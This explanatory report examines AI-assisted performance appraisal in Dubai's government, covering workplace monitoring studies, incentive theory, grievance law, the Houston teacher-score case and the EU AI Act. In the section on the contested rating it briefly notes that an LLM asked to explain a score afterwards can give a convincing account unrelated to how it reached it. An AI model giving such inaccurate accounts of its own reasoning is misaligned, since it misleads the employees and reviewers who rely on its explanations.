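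Some workplace evidence supports this. In *The power of precision*, Deng, Lu and colleagues surveyed employees in conventional jobs several times and concluded that algorithmic monitoring and performance management can make an organisation seem fairer, which in turn can improve well-being. Surveys like this cannot fully separate the effect of the software from that of the employers who choose it, because a well-run employer may have both better software and happier staff.

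Other researchers have found harm, and *Looking at both sides of algorithmic control and employee well-being* (Zhang, Ling and Yang, 2026) describes the findings on well-being as contradictory. The contradiction may partly reflect real differences between jobs, because "algorithmic control" can mean a clear record of finished work in one job and constant surveillance in another.

### Fewer objections can mean two different things

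Al Falasi hopes that AI will reduce disagreements between employees and managers. Objections could fall for a good reason or a bad one, so a fall alone would not show that AI had done this.

Suppose an entity has 1,000 employees and managers rate 100 of them too low. Fifty of those 100 object. After the entity introduces an AI tool, only 20 employees object.

| | Before AI | Ratings improve | Employees give up |
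|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings that are too low | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Share of those employees who object | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Objections | 50 | 20 | 20 |

The last two columns have the same number of objections. In one, 60 more employees have a fair rating. In the other, the ratings are as bad as before, and 30 employees who would once have objected now say nothing. They may think that nobody can argue with a computer, or that their manager can no longer change the result.

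Employees can calmly accept worse treatment from AI. In the 2025 experiment in which AI systems rated workers far more strictly than human managers did, workers under AI management tolerated lower pay without losing motivation. An employer who looked only at morale and complaints would not have noticed a problem.

Employees who say nothing may also be changing their behaviour. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, surveyed 435 European online workers in three rounds. They distinguish between complying with surveillance, altering it and resisting it, and argue that workers' reactions depend partly on whether the software takes their work out of context. Online workers are easier to replace than most government employees, so the mix of responses may differ in a government office.

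To find out which column it was in, an entity could ask independent raters to review a random sample of appraisals, including those of employees who didn't object. It could also ask employees anonymously whether they had disagreed with their rating and, if so, why they hadn't objected. The entity could then compare the number of objections it received with roughly how many there should have been.

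### Working under an AI observer

People often criticise AI assessment when they can do so without consequences for themselves. In an experiment reported in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024), groups of students spent a few minutes on a video call thinking of ideas for a theme park. Some believed a research assistant was monitoring them, and others believed AI was. The "AI" was an account the researchers had set up.

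After three minutes, every group got a message to come up with more ideas. The students then worked alone for five minutes. Those under the supposed AI produced an average of 6.1 ideas, compared with 8.4 for those under the research assistant. When the researchers asked for comments on the study, 31% of the AI group criticised the surveillance, compared with 7% of the other group.

The assistant had spoken to the students, while the AI account had sent text, which could explain some of the difference. So Schlund and Zitek repeated the experiment with written messages in both groups. The gap narrowed but did not disappear, with 6.2 ideas under AI and 7.7 under a person.

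Students assessed by AI also felt they had less autonomy. This seemed to explain why they were more critical, but not why they came up with fewer ideas. They may have put in less effort out of annoyance, or found the AI distracting. The students also spent only five minutes inventing theme park rides, so the results may not apply to a year in a permit office, where people have time to get used to the software and more reason to keep working.

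### Feedback from AI can help, even if employees dislike the source

An earlier experiment had a more encouraging result. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) analyses an experiment in which a financial services company gave 265 employees feedback on their work. The company chose at random whether the feedback came from AI or a manager, and separately chose which of the two to name as the source. Some employees were therefore told that AI feedback came from a manager, and others that a manager's feedback came from AI.

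One study separated the effect of the feedback's quality from that of employees' feelings about AI by comparing both who wrote the feedback and who employees were told had written it. Employees who received AI feedback performed 12.9% better than those who received a manager's. The AI identified more mistakes and suggested more ways to correct each one. But employees who were told their feedback came from AI performed 5.4% worse than those told it came from a manager, regardless of who wrote it.

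If the 12.9% gain and the 5.4% loss simply combine, openly using AI would still leave performance about 7% higher than openly using managers (1.129 × 0.946 = 1.068). Employees who thought the feedback came from AI trusted it less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. The performance loss was smaller among employees who had been with the company longer.

Tong and colleagues suggest that companies could use AI to give feedback to experienced staff and have human managers give it to new staff. It would not be sensible for a government entity to hide the AI to avoid the loss. Employees would probably find out, and they can hardly correct a mistake in an assessment if they don't know how the assessment was made.

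The experiment involved a job with well-structured tasks and took place before LLM chatbots came into wide use. Today's tools can comment on a much wider range of work, and employees have far more experience of AI, including its mistakes, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to 2026. The basic design remains more useful, because it shows that people can learn from AI feedback and resent it at the same time. The experiment also tested feedback meant to improve performance, which is easier to accept than a rating that decides a promotion.

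### People present themselves differently to AI

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applying for jobs or college places. People who expected AI to assess them emphasised their analytical side and played down their intuition and emotions, because they believed AI values analysis more.

In one study, participants rated how analytically they approached tasks on a seven-point scale. Their average rating was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a person to assess them and 5.85 when they expected AI to. Expecting a human assessor raised the average less than half as much as expecting AI did.

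Such a small shift can still change who gets a job. Goergen and colleagues imagined an employer who accepted only candidates scoring above 6. About 27% of participants would have passed if AI assessed them but not if a person did. They chose 6 as an example, and other cut-offs produced a similar pattern.

The belief behind this behaviour may be wrong, and it is easy to change. In another task, participants ranked eight of their traits, four of them analytical. Those who first wrote down why an algorithm might also judge emotions and intuition ranked the analytical traits even lower than people facing a human assessor did. They seem to have ranked their traits by their latest idea of what would earn a good assessment.

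Leaving the final decision to a person helps only partly. When participants read that AI would do the early assessment and a person would then decide, their answers fell between those for AI alone and those for a person alone. Employees in Dubai might respond similarly to any AI-assisted rating, even if a manager signs it.

Appraisals differ from job applications because the manager already knows the employee. The effect would probably be strongest in self-assessments. An employee who spent the spring calming a dispute between two departments might accurately write that she "cut the average response time by four days" but leave out the patience that made it possible, which her manager most needed to know about.

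If many employees did this, the summaries would start to look alike. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior*, advise employers to be open about what the AI evaluates and to check regularly whether people's answers are becoming more uniform. Employees who are told the criteria don't have to guess them, but they can also tailor their summaries to them more precisely.

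### What electronic monitoring does to performance and stress

AI assessment needs records of work, which employers have collected electronically for decades. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples to examine how monitoring correlates with outcomes such as job satisfaction. A negative correlation means that monitored employees had less of the outcome.

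| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Harmful behaviour at work, such as wasting time or resources | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

The effects on employees are small. Monitoring has a correlation of 0.11 with stress, so it accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress. Monitored employees did not perform better on average, even though monitoring is expected to improve performance. They also reported slightly more of the behaviour that monitoring is supposed to prevent, although some employers may have started monitoring because of that behaviour.

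Averages like these can hide large differences between workplaces. The correlation with stress was zero in laboratory studies and 0.16 in real workplaces, perhaps because students in a laboratory study can leave after an hour. The correlation with job satisfaction was −0.25 with performance targets and −0.08 without them, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Dubai's appraisals already use targets, so the −0.25 figure may be more relevant.

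Half the studies date from 2009 or earlier, when monitoring often meant timing calls or counting entries in a database. Modern AI can assess what an employee wrote as well as how fast they wrote it, which might make monitoring more useful or make it feel more intrusive.

Some evidence favours frequent assessment. In a study of employees whose employer monitored their calls electronically, *The Invisible Eye?* reports that shorter gaps between assessments were associated with better call quality. However, call centres suit monitoring unusually well because a recording contains nearly all of the work. Recording a policy adviser's calls would miss most of their work.

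### Why rewarding speed can reduce care

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why measuring work more precisely can make it worse. Their explanation, known as the multitask argument, applies to any job with several tasks when the employer can measure some of them much better than others.

Consider a licensing officer who can put effort into speed (*s*) and care (*c*). Both use the same hours and attention, so the faster the officer works, the harder it becomes to take care. A simple way to write the officer's personal cost of effort is:

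cost = ½(*s*² + *c*² + *sc*)

The last term, *sc*, represents the competition between the two tasks. The officer adds effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which gives two conditions:

reward for speed = *s* + *c*/2

reward for care = *c* + *s*/2

The rewards can include professional pride and a manager's good opinion as well as money. If each reward is worth 9 at first, the officer chooses 6 units of speed and 6 of care.

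Now the entity starts basing ratings on the number of files closed, and the reward for speed rises to 13.5. The officer's best choice becomes 12 units of speed and 3 of care. Speed has doubled and care has halved, even though the reward for care is still 9. Care has fallen because working faster makes it harder, not because the officer has become lazy or dishonest.

Whether the public gains depends on how much care matters relative to speed. If one unit of care is worth *w* units of speed, the value of the officer's work goes from 6 + 6*w* to 12 + 3*w*, which is an improvement only if *w* is less than 2. The count of closed files would rise whether the officer handled temporary parking permits or fire safety certificates. For parking permits, a faster decision may well be worth a few extra mistakes, but the same change could be dangerous for fire safety certificates.

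Holmström and Milgrom concluded that if an employer can't measure an important task, it may do better to pay a fixed salary than to reward the task it can measure. Another solution is to divide the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest.

AI could offer a third solution by measuring care. If the reward for care also rose to 13.5, the officer would choose 9 units of each, and both would improve. This is probably the best theoretical argument for AI in appraisals. The argument holds only if the tool measures care itself, for example by checking whether decisions follow the rules and the evidence. If the tool gives credit for long explanations, writing them becomes a third task that takes time from the other two.

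Employees can also raise a measured total without doing more useful work. An officer whose rating depends on closed files could start with the easy ones and leave difficult applicants waiting, or refuse an application over a missing page and count it a second time when the applicant returns. A tool could check for these patterns, but some refusals over missing pages are correct, and the tool will usually have less information than the officer about which ones.

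### What happened in public services

The multitask argument is important for government work, which often has several goals at once and results that are hard to measure. Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, studied this in Nigeria's civil service by combining independent engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects with a survey of how the responsible organisations managed their staff.

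Organisations that gave civil servants more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer. This fits the multitask argument, since an official who has to satisfy a set of indicators may have less freedom to deal with a late supplier or a flooded site.

The study was not an experiment, however, so tighter monitoring could be a response to failing projects rather than their cause. The study also measured ordinary management practices and did not involve AI. International Growth Centre (2017) describes a similar pattern in Ghana and warns that reforms based on stronger incentives could backfire. Finding the pattern in a second country makes coincidence less likely, but it does not show whether the monitoring or the failing projects came first.

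Better assessment can still improve public service. In the experiment with Chinese civil servants, hiding the evaluator's identity seems to have improved their work. Both groups were evaluated, so the improvement came from the evaluation's design. The experiment provides stronger evidence of cause and effect than the African studies do, and it suggests that DGHR should compare different evaluation designs, not just different amounts of measurement.

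### Choices that change the effect

Feedback without penalties looks like the most promising choice. In their last experiment, Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in telephone sales while AI or a person analysed a sample of their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate them, people felt less autonomy under AI than under a person (2.49 against 2.85 out of 7). The difference was within the range of chance when the purpose was to help them develop (3.18 against 3.03). People also expressed less intention to quit when the purpose was development rather than evaluation, whether AI or a person analysed their calls.

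Employees may accept assessment by AI more easily than assessment by a person. Raveendhran and Fast (2021) argue that people accept tracking more easily when it gives them information and no person is watching. For example, a permit officer might be glad to learn privately that her letters confuse applicants, but less glad if her manager read the same comment.

Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring was more strongly linked to stress when the system gave employees feedback (0.27) than when it didn't (−0.02). Job satisfaction was also lower with feedback. Much of that feedback may have been that employees were behind target. Too few studies looked at monitoring for employees' own development to test whether it avoided the extra stress.

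This is awkward for Dubai, because an annual appraisal is by definition an evaluation. An entity could give employees a private feedback tool during the year and keep its data out of the appraisal, but it would then lose some of the evidence that makes AI attractive to Al Falasi. If the entity promised to keep feedback separate from appraisal and later used the data in a dismissal, employees would have good reason to distrust its future promises.

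Some other choices involve less of a trade-off:

- Collect less, and explain it. Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that employees had better attitudes towards monitoring that was more transparent and less invasive. Monitoring without a stated purpose brought no gain in performance.
- Make the monitoring predictable. According to Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, continuous or unpredictable monitoring has a worse effect on attitudes, and monitoring used for punishment does more damage to job satisfaction.
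- Let employees add context before anyone sees a score. This responds directly to the complaint that algorithms leave it out, although the experiment with the videos suggests that it won't satisfy everyone.

### Little evidence from the Gulf

The review by Siegel and colleagues included 40 studies from the United States and none from a Gulf country. No published experiment seems to have tested how government employees in the Gulf react to being rated by AI. DGHR's research with the American University in Dubai is about employees' readiness to use AI, and someone who is happy to draft letters with it may still object to being rated by it.

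Employees in Dubai could react more or less favourably than the participants in these studies. A foreign employee who can lose a job over one bottom rating has more to fear from a mistake than most of those participants, and may be less willing to complain about it. But employees and managers in Dubai come from many countries, so employees there might value a common standard more than American university staff do.

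Dubai may already have some relevant experience. Tong and colleagues, citing a 2020 press report, mention that a company called Enaible had licensed its software to Dubai's customs agency. The software tracks how employees work, gives each a "productivity score" and suggests ways to be more efficient. The licence doesn't show how widely the agency used the software, whether it still uses it or whether any scores were used in appraisals. If the agency recorded how its staff responded, those records would be more useful to DGHR than another experiment with American students.

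## How could an employee challenge a rating made with AI?

A Dubai government employee can appeal a rating to a committee in their own entity, and probably then to a central committee for the whole government. According to Al Bayan, Al Falasi promised in November that both routes would remain whether an official or AI made the decision. He did not promise that employees could see how an AI tool had reached its result, and an appeal may be hard to win without that information.

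### The entity's own committee

Under the Government of Dubai's 2018 law, the director general of each entity appoints a Grievances and Complaints Committee. It has a chair, a deputy and three other members, and must include specialists in human resources and law. Its members may not sit on the committee that punishes misconduct.

The committee can clearly hear challenges to ratings, because the law's article on dismissal for poor performance refers to employees contesting a "does not meet expectations" rating before it. Gulf News reports that the 2018 resolution on appraisal also sets out how employees can seek a review of their appraisal. It is unclear whether that review is a separate first step or the same as a grievance to the committee.

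The time limits at this stage are unclear too. A 2019 resolution governs the procedure. Dubai Media Incorporated's *Hamdan bin Mohammed issues Resolution on sanctions, grievances and complaints* reports that the misconduct committee has 30 days to decide a case, but gives no deadline for filing or deciding a grievance. Federal employees have five working days to challenge an administrative penalty, according to the UAE Government portal, but that rule does not apply to Dubai's staff.

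Before punishing an employee for misconduct, an entity must carry out a written investigation, hear the employee's defence and give reasons in its decision. The law requires none of this for a rating, even a low one. The manager must discuss the result with the employee, but a discussion leaves little for a committee to examine later.

The committee's independence is also limited. The director general appoints its members, appoints the committee that reviews the entity's appraisals, and signs any dismissal. If the director general had also chosen the AI tool, a member who found a fault in it would be criticising the choice of the person who appointed them.

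### The central committee

An employee who loses a grievance before their entity's committee can go to the Central Grievances Committee, which Dubai reorganised in March 2026 through Decree No. 5. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues Decree on the Central Grievances Committee*, the employee has 14 working days to do so after receiving written notice of the entity committee's decision, and can go to the central committee without a decision if the entity committee misses its deadline.

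The chairman of the Executive Council appoints the members who decide cases, and they have legal and HR expertise. One represents DGHR, which would probably have written the rules for any AI-assisted appraisal. The General Secretariat of the Executive Council and the Supreme Legislative Committee also have seats, so DGHR would not judge its own system alone.

The committee's decisions bind the entity, and no other administrative body can overturn them. The employee can still go to court. For money owed, such as an unpaid raise, the 2018 law sets a limit of two years from the date the right arose.

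The central committee can very likely still hear a complaint about a rating, at least when the rating affects promotion or dismissal. Before 2026 it could, because the 2015 resolution that set out its powers expressly covered performance appraisal reports, as Emirates 24/7 reported at the time. The new decree repeals that resolution, and the decree's official summary refers more generally to final decisions that affect an employee's legal and employment status, role or working conditions. The 2018 law also allows an employee to take a decision to the central committee after contesting it in the entity.

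The permitted grounds may be a bigger obstacle. They include misapplying the law, failing to follow essential procedures, abusing authority and acting without a valid reason. An employee whose manager never discussed the rating with her has an obvious procedural complaint. But an employee who simply thinks her work deserved a higher rating would need to know why she got the lower one to show that there was no valid reason for it.

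The committee plans to decide cases faster, simplify filing and make employees more aware of their rights, according to Dubai Media Office's *Central Grievance Committee for Dubai Government Employees announces Strategic Plan for 2026–2028*. The published aims include nothing about AI or technical expertise. Military departments have their own grievance system under a 2024 DGHR resolution.

### One contested rating

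Suppose Nadia, a foreign permit officer, has a target of 1,000 standard hours of completed files. An AI tool credits her with 720 and proposes the rating "does not meet expectations". Her manager accepts it.

Before Nadia went on sick leave for several weeks, she had finished 60 complex files except for the final signature. Each file was worth four standard hours. Colleagues signed them, and the tool credited all the hours to those colleagues. With those 240 hours, her total would have been 960 hours, or 96% of the target instead of 72%.

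An employee might see only a figure of 72% for her performance. It seems low to her, but she can't say why. She files a grievance with her entity's committee, which asks the HR department whether the figure matches the one in the system. It does, so the committee rejects her grievance.

She now has 14 working days, or nearly three weeks, to go to the central committee. But the rejection made her rating final, so the director general can already give her notice of dismissal, which is one month in her case. If she receives notice at once and files on the last day, the central committee has about ten days to decide before her job ends. Neither the law nor the official summary of the decree mentions pausing the dismissal while she waits.

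The central committee could overturn the rating if she proved the mistake. To do that she would need four things.

| What Nadia needs to see | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The source records: every file credited to her, with its history | 60 files that she prepared are missing |
| The method: the weights, the rule for dividing credit and the software version | The tool credits whoever signs a file |
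| The AI's part: what it proposed and what the manager changed | It proposed the lowest rating, and the manager changed nothing |
| The manager's own reasons | Whether the manager had any reason other than the 72% |

The records matter most here, because Nadia would recognise the missing files as soon as she saw the list. She might not need the software's code. In a case about written work, she would need the instructions given to the LLM, the documents it read and its original answer. The entity would have to save these when it made the rating, since the supplier might replace the model before the grievance began. Asking the LLM to explain the score afterwards is a poor substitute, because it can produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached the score.

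To prove that colleagues received credit for her files, Nadia would need part of their records. The committee could hide their names and ratings but still show her what each person did on each file, perhaps labelling them "officer 1" and "officer 2".

### What Dubai's data and AI rules give her

The UAE's data protection law, Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021, gives Nadia no rights against a Dubai government entity because it excludes government data and government authorities that control or process personal data. If she worked for an ordinary private company in Dubai, she could use the law to obtain and correct her personal data. She could also object to automated decisions that seriously affect her and, with some exceptions, ask for a person to review them.

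Dubai's data law, Law No. 26 of 2015, applies to government entities. It mainly governs how they publish data and exchange it with each other, including how they protect confidential information. It would be relevant if an entity took attendance or customer data from another entity for appraisals, but it is not designed to help an employee inspect or contest a rating.

The rules closest to what Nadia needs are the voluntary AI ethics principles and guidelines that Smart Dubai, now part of Digital Dubai, published in 2019. They recommend telling people when AI makes significant decisions about them, explaining the main factors behind a decision, and building in a way to appeal. An entity that followed them would show Nadia much of the evidence in the table, but she could not force an entity to follow them.

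Digital Dubai also announced an AI policy for government entities in April 2025. Entities may have to follow the policy as a government instruction, which would make it stronger than a set of ethical principles. But an instruction to entities is not a right that an employee can enforce, and it is unclear whether the central committee would treat a breach as a reason to cancel a rating.

| Rule | Binding on Dubai's entities? | What it offers an employee with a disputed rating |
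|---|---|---|
| Law No. 8 of 2018 | Yes | A grievance in the entity, then an appeal |
| Decree No. 5 of 2026 | Yes | A central decision that the entity must follow |
| Law No. 26 of 2015 (Dubai data) | Yes | Protection of confidential data, but no way to contest a rating |
| Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021 | No, government bodies are exempt | Nothing against the entity |
| Digital Dubai's 2025 AI policy | Probably, as an internal instruction | Common standards, with no clear individual right |
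| 2019 AI ethics guidelines | No | Notice, explanation and appeal, as recommendations |
| DGHR's June 2026 white paper | No | Guidance on governing AI agents in HR |

Under a general provision of the 2018 law, any internal rule or decision of an entity is void if it conflicts with the law or with legislation issued under it. DGHR must ask the entity to stop applying the rule or decision and correct it. The approved system requires a manager to carry out the appraisal, so if an entity let software issue ratings without one, an employee could argue that the rating was invalid even if the software had counted everything correctly.

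DGHR could also write the missing rules itself. It could use a procedural guide to require that employees receive the four items in Nadia's table, though a resolution from the chairman of the Executive Council would protect them better.

### The Houston teachers who could not check their scores

The best-known legal case about an appraisal score that nobody could check comes from Houston, Texas. The score came from a statistical model rather than modern AI, but the teachers it rated had much the same problem as Nadia.

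The Houston Independent School District rated teachers partly on a score from the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a product of the software company SAS. EVAAS estimated how much a teacher's students had improved on standardised tests and compared that with the average improvement of similar students across Texas. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate was:

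teacher index = (students' average growth − expected growth) ÷ standard error

The result placed the teacher in one of five categories. On SAS's usual scale, an index below −2 is "well below" average, the lowest category, and one between −2 and −1 is "below". Suppose a teacher's students improved by 2.4 points less than expected. If the standard error is 1.5, the index is −1.6 and the teacher is rated "below" average. If the standard error is 1.1, the index is about −2.2 and the teacher is rated "well below" average.

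A teacher could look up her own students' test results, but these were only a small part of the calculation. The expected growth and the standard error depended on many other students' results and on SAS's equations. SAS treated its software as a trade secret and would not disclose it to the teachers or the district. The district did not check the scores itself, yet it had set a goal of removing 85% of the teachers EVAAS rated ineffective.

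Correcting a known mistake was also difficult. The district told teachers that it could not recalculate one person's score alone. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

The Houston Federation of Teachers and several teachers sued the district in 2014. They argued, among other things, that it was violating their right to due process. Under the US Constitution, that right requires a public employer to follow fair procedures before taking away a job that the law protects. Courts had already held that a teacher facing dismissal must be told the reasons in enough detail to be able to show any error in them.

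Houston's school district conceded that teachers could not independently verify their scores. It argued that the Constitution did not entitle them to reproduce the scores down to the last decimal point. In May 2017 Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, rejected that argument. He compared the case with an earlier one in which air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory destroyed the samples, so nobody could retest them. In his view, the teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores.

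The judge did not order SAS to reveal its software. He wrote that if a public agency's secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to overturn the agency's policy and leave the trade secret intact. That puts the burden on the employer, which, unlike the employee, can choose a different product.

The ruling was narrower than some accounts suggest. Smith allowed the teachers to go to trial on their claim that being unable to check their scores violated due process, but he did not finally decide that claim. He rejected their argument that EVAAS was too inaccurate for the district to use at all, reasoning that the Constitution lets governments use fairly imprecise methods.

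The two sides settled in October 2017, before trial. The district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable. It also agreed to consult a panel, which included teachers, on its appraisal system, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

The ruling has no legal force in Dubai, where employees have different rights, but it is still a useful warning for anyone buying an appraisal tool. If DGHR or an entity bought one without securing access to its records and method, a grievance committee could not give an employee information that the government itself did not have. The purchase contract would therefore have to guarantee that access.

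### What the EU will require

European employers will have to provide much of this information by law. The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is used to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or to make decisions about promotion and dismissal. The rules for high-risk AI in employment were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. Like the Houston ruling, these rules do not govern how Dubai appraises its employees.

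Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check data quality, test accuracy and write technical documentation. They must also design each system to keep logs and to let a person understand, override and stop it. Employers will have to assign trained people to oversee the system and tell workers and their representatives before using it. Public bodies must also assess how it could affect people's rights before they use it.

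The most relevant right for someone like Nadia lets a person seriously affected by a decision ask the employer for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This explanation would cover two rows of her table, the AI's part and the reasons. It is less certain to include the full list of files, although Europe's separate data protection law gives people access to their own personal data.

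An employer that uses AI only to collect evidence might still have these duties. The act has an exception for narrow or preparatory tasks, but it never covers profiling, which includes automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's performance at work. So a tool that drafts a list of achievements may not qualify, even though its task seems preparatory. A tool that proposes a rating would not qualify, though one that only sorts documents by date might.

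The rules require employers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is too short for annual appraisals. If a tool misread a document in January and the employee received her rating the following January, the employer could already have deleted the relevant log. Dubai would need a longer minimum period, covering the whole appraisal year and the time for any grievance and court case.

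Dubai could benefit from the act without copying it. A company that sells the same appraisal product in Europe will have to write the documentation and build in the logs anyway, so DGHR could ask for both at little extra cost.

### Can a human reviewer correct the AI?

Human review is the obvious safeguard. In Nadia's case, a five-minute call to one of her colleagues could tell a committee member who had prepared the 60 files. A person can also consider circumstances that nobody recorded, hear the employee's side and take responsibility for the result.

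The main objection is that reviewers may simply approve what the AI produced. Managers who see a proposed score tend to move towards it. A grievance committee is in a weaker position than a manager because its members may never have seen the employee's work. They have to weigh a precise score signed by a manager against the claims of an employee who has an obvious interest in a higher rating.

From 2014, a computer system in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, the research group AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019. The reasons included lack of time, fear of their supervisors' reaction and a belief that the system was objective. Some of the unchanged results were no doubt correct, but that only partly explains the low figure.

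Adding reviewers may not help if they rely on earlier reviewers' judgments. Suppose a manager, a calibration committee and a grievance committee each find half of all mistakes. If they check the evidence independently, all three miss only one mistake in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125). If the two committees trust the manager instead of checking, half of all mistakes remain, even though all three have approved the rating.

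In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A bank employee's formal approval at the end did not change that. By the same reasoning, some AI-assisted appraisal ratings would count as automated decisions, depending on what the manager actually did.

An entity could test whether its reviewers do more than approve ratings by giving them 40 old appraisals, 20 sound and 20 with planted mistakes, such as missing files or an achievement credited to the wrong person. If the reviewers upheld all 20 sound ratings and 18 of the faulty ones, their approval would be little evidence that a rating was correct. Reviewers who overturned nearly every rating would be no better, because they would also cancel correct ones.

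Reviewers would do better if they had the source records before seeing the AI's score, enough time to read them, and the authority to change a rating without having to give more justification than they would for upholding it. They should also write down which records they relied on. DGHR is already responsible for training committee members, so it could include the test with planted mistakes in that training.

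This would take time, but an entity would not have to review every rating so closely. If 3% of an entity's 1,000 employees received the lowest rating, independently checking all of those ratings would mean 30 cases a year. Checking them before they took effect would also protect employees who were too afraid to complain to a grievance committee.

Even a good reviewer usually looks at one employee at a time, but the rule that took 60 files from Nadia would also take files from anyone else who went on leave before signing. Decree No. 5 requires the central committee's members and staff to keep its documents and decisions confidential, as Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues Decree on Central Grievances Committee* (2026) also reports. Other officers might therefore never learn that she had won. The entity would know, and could correct the rule and recalculate every rating it had affected,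 but the official summary of the decree includes no requirement to do so.
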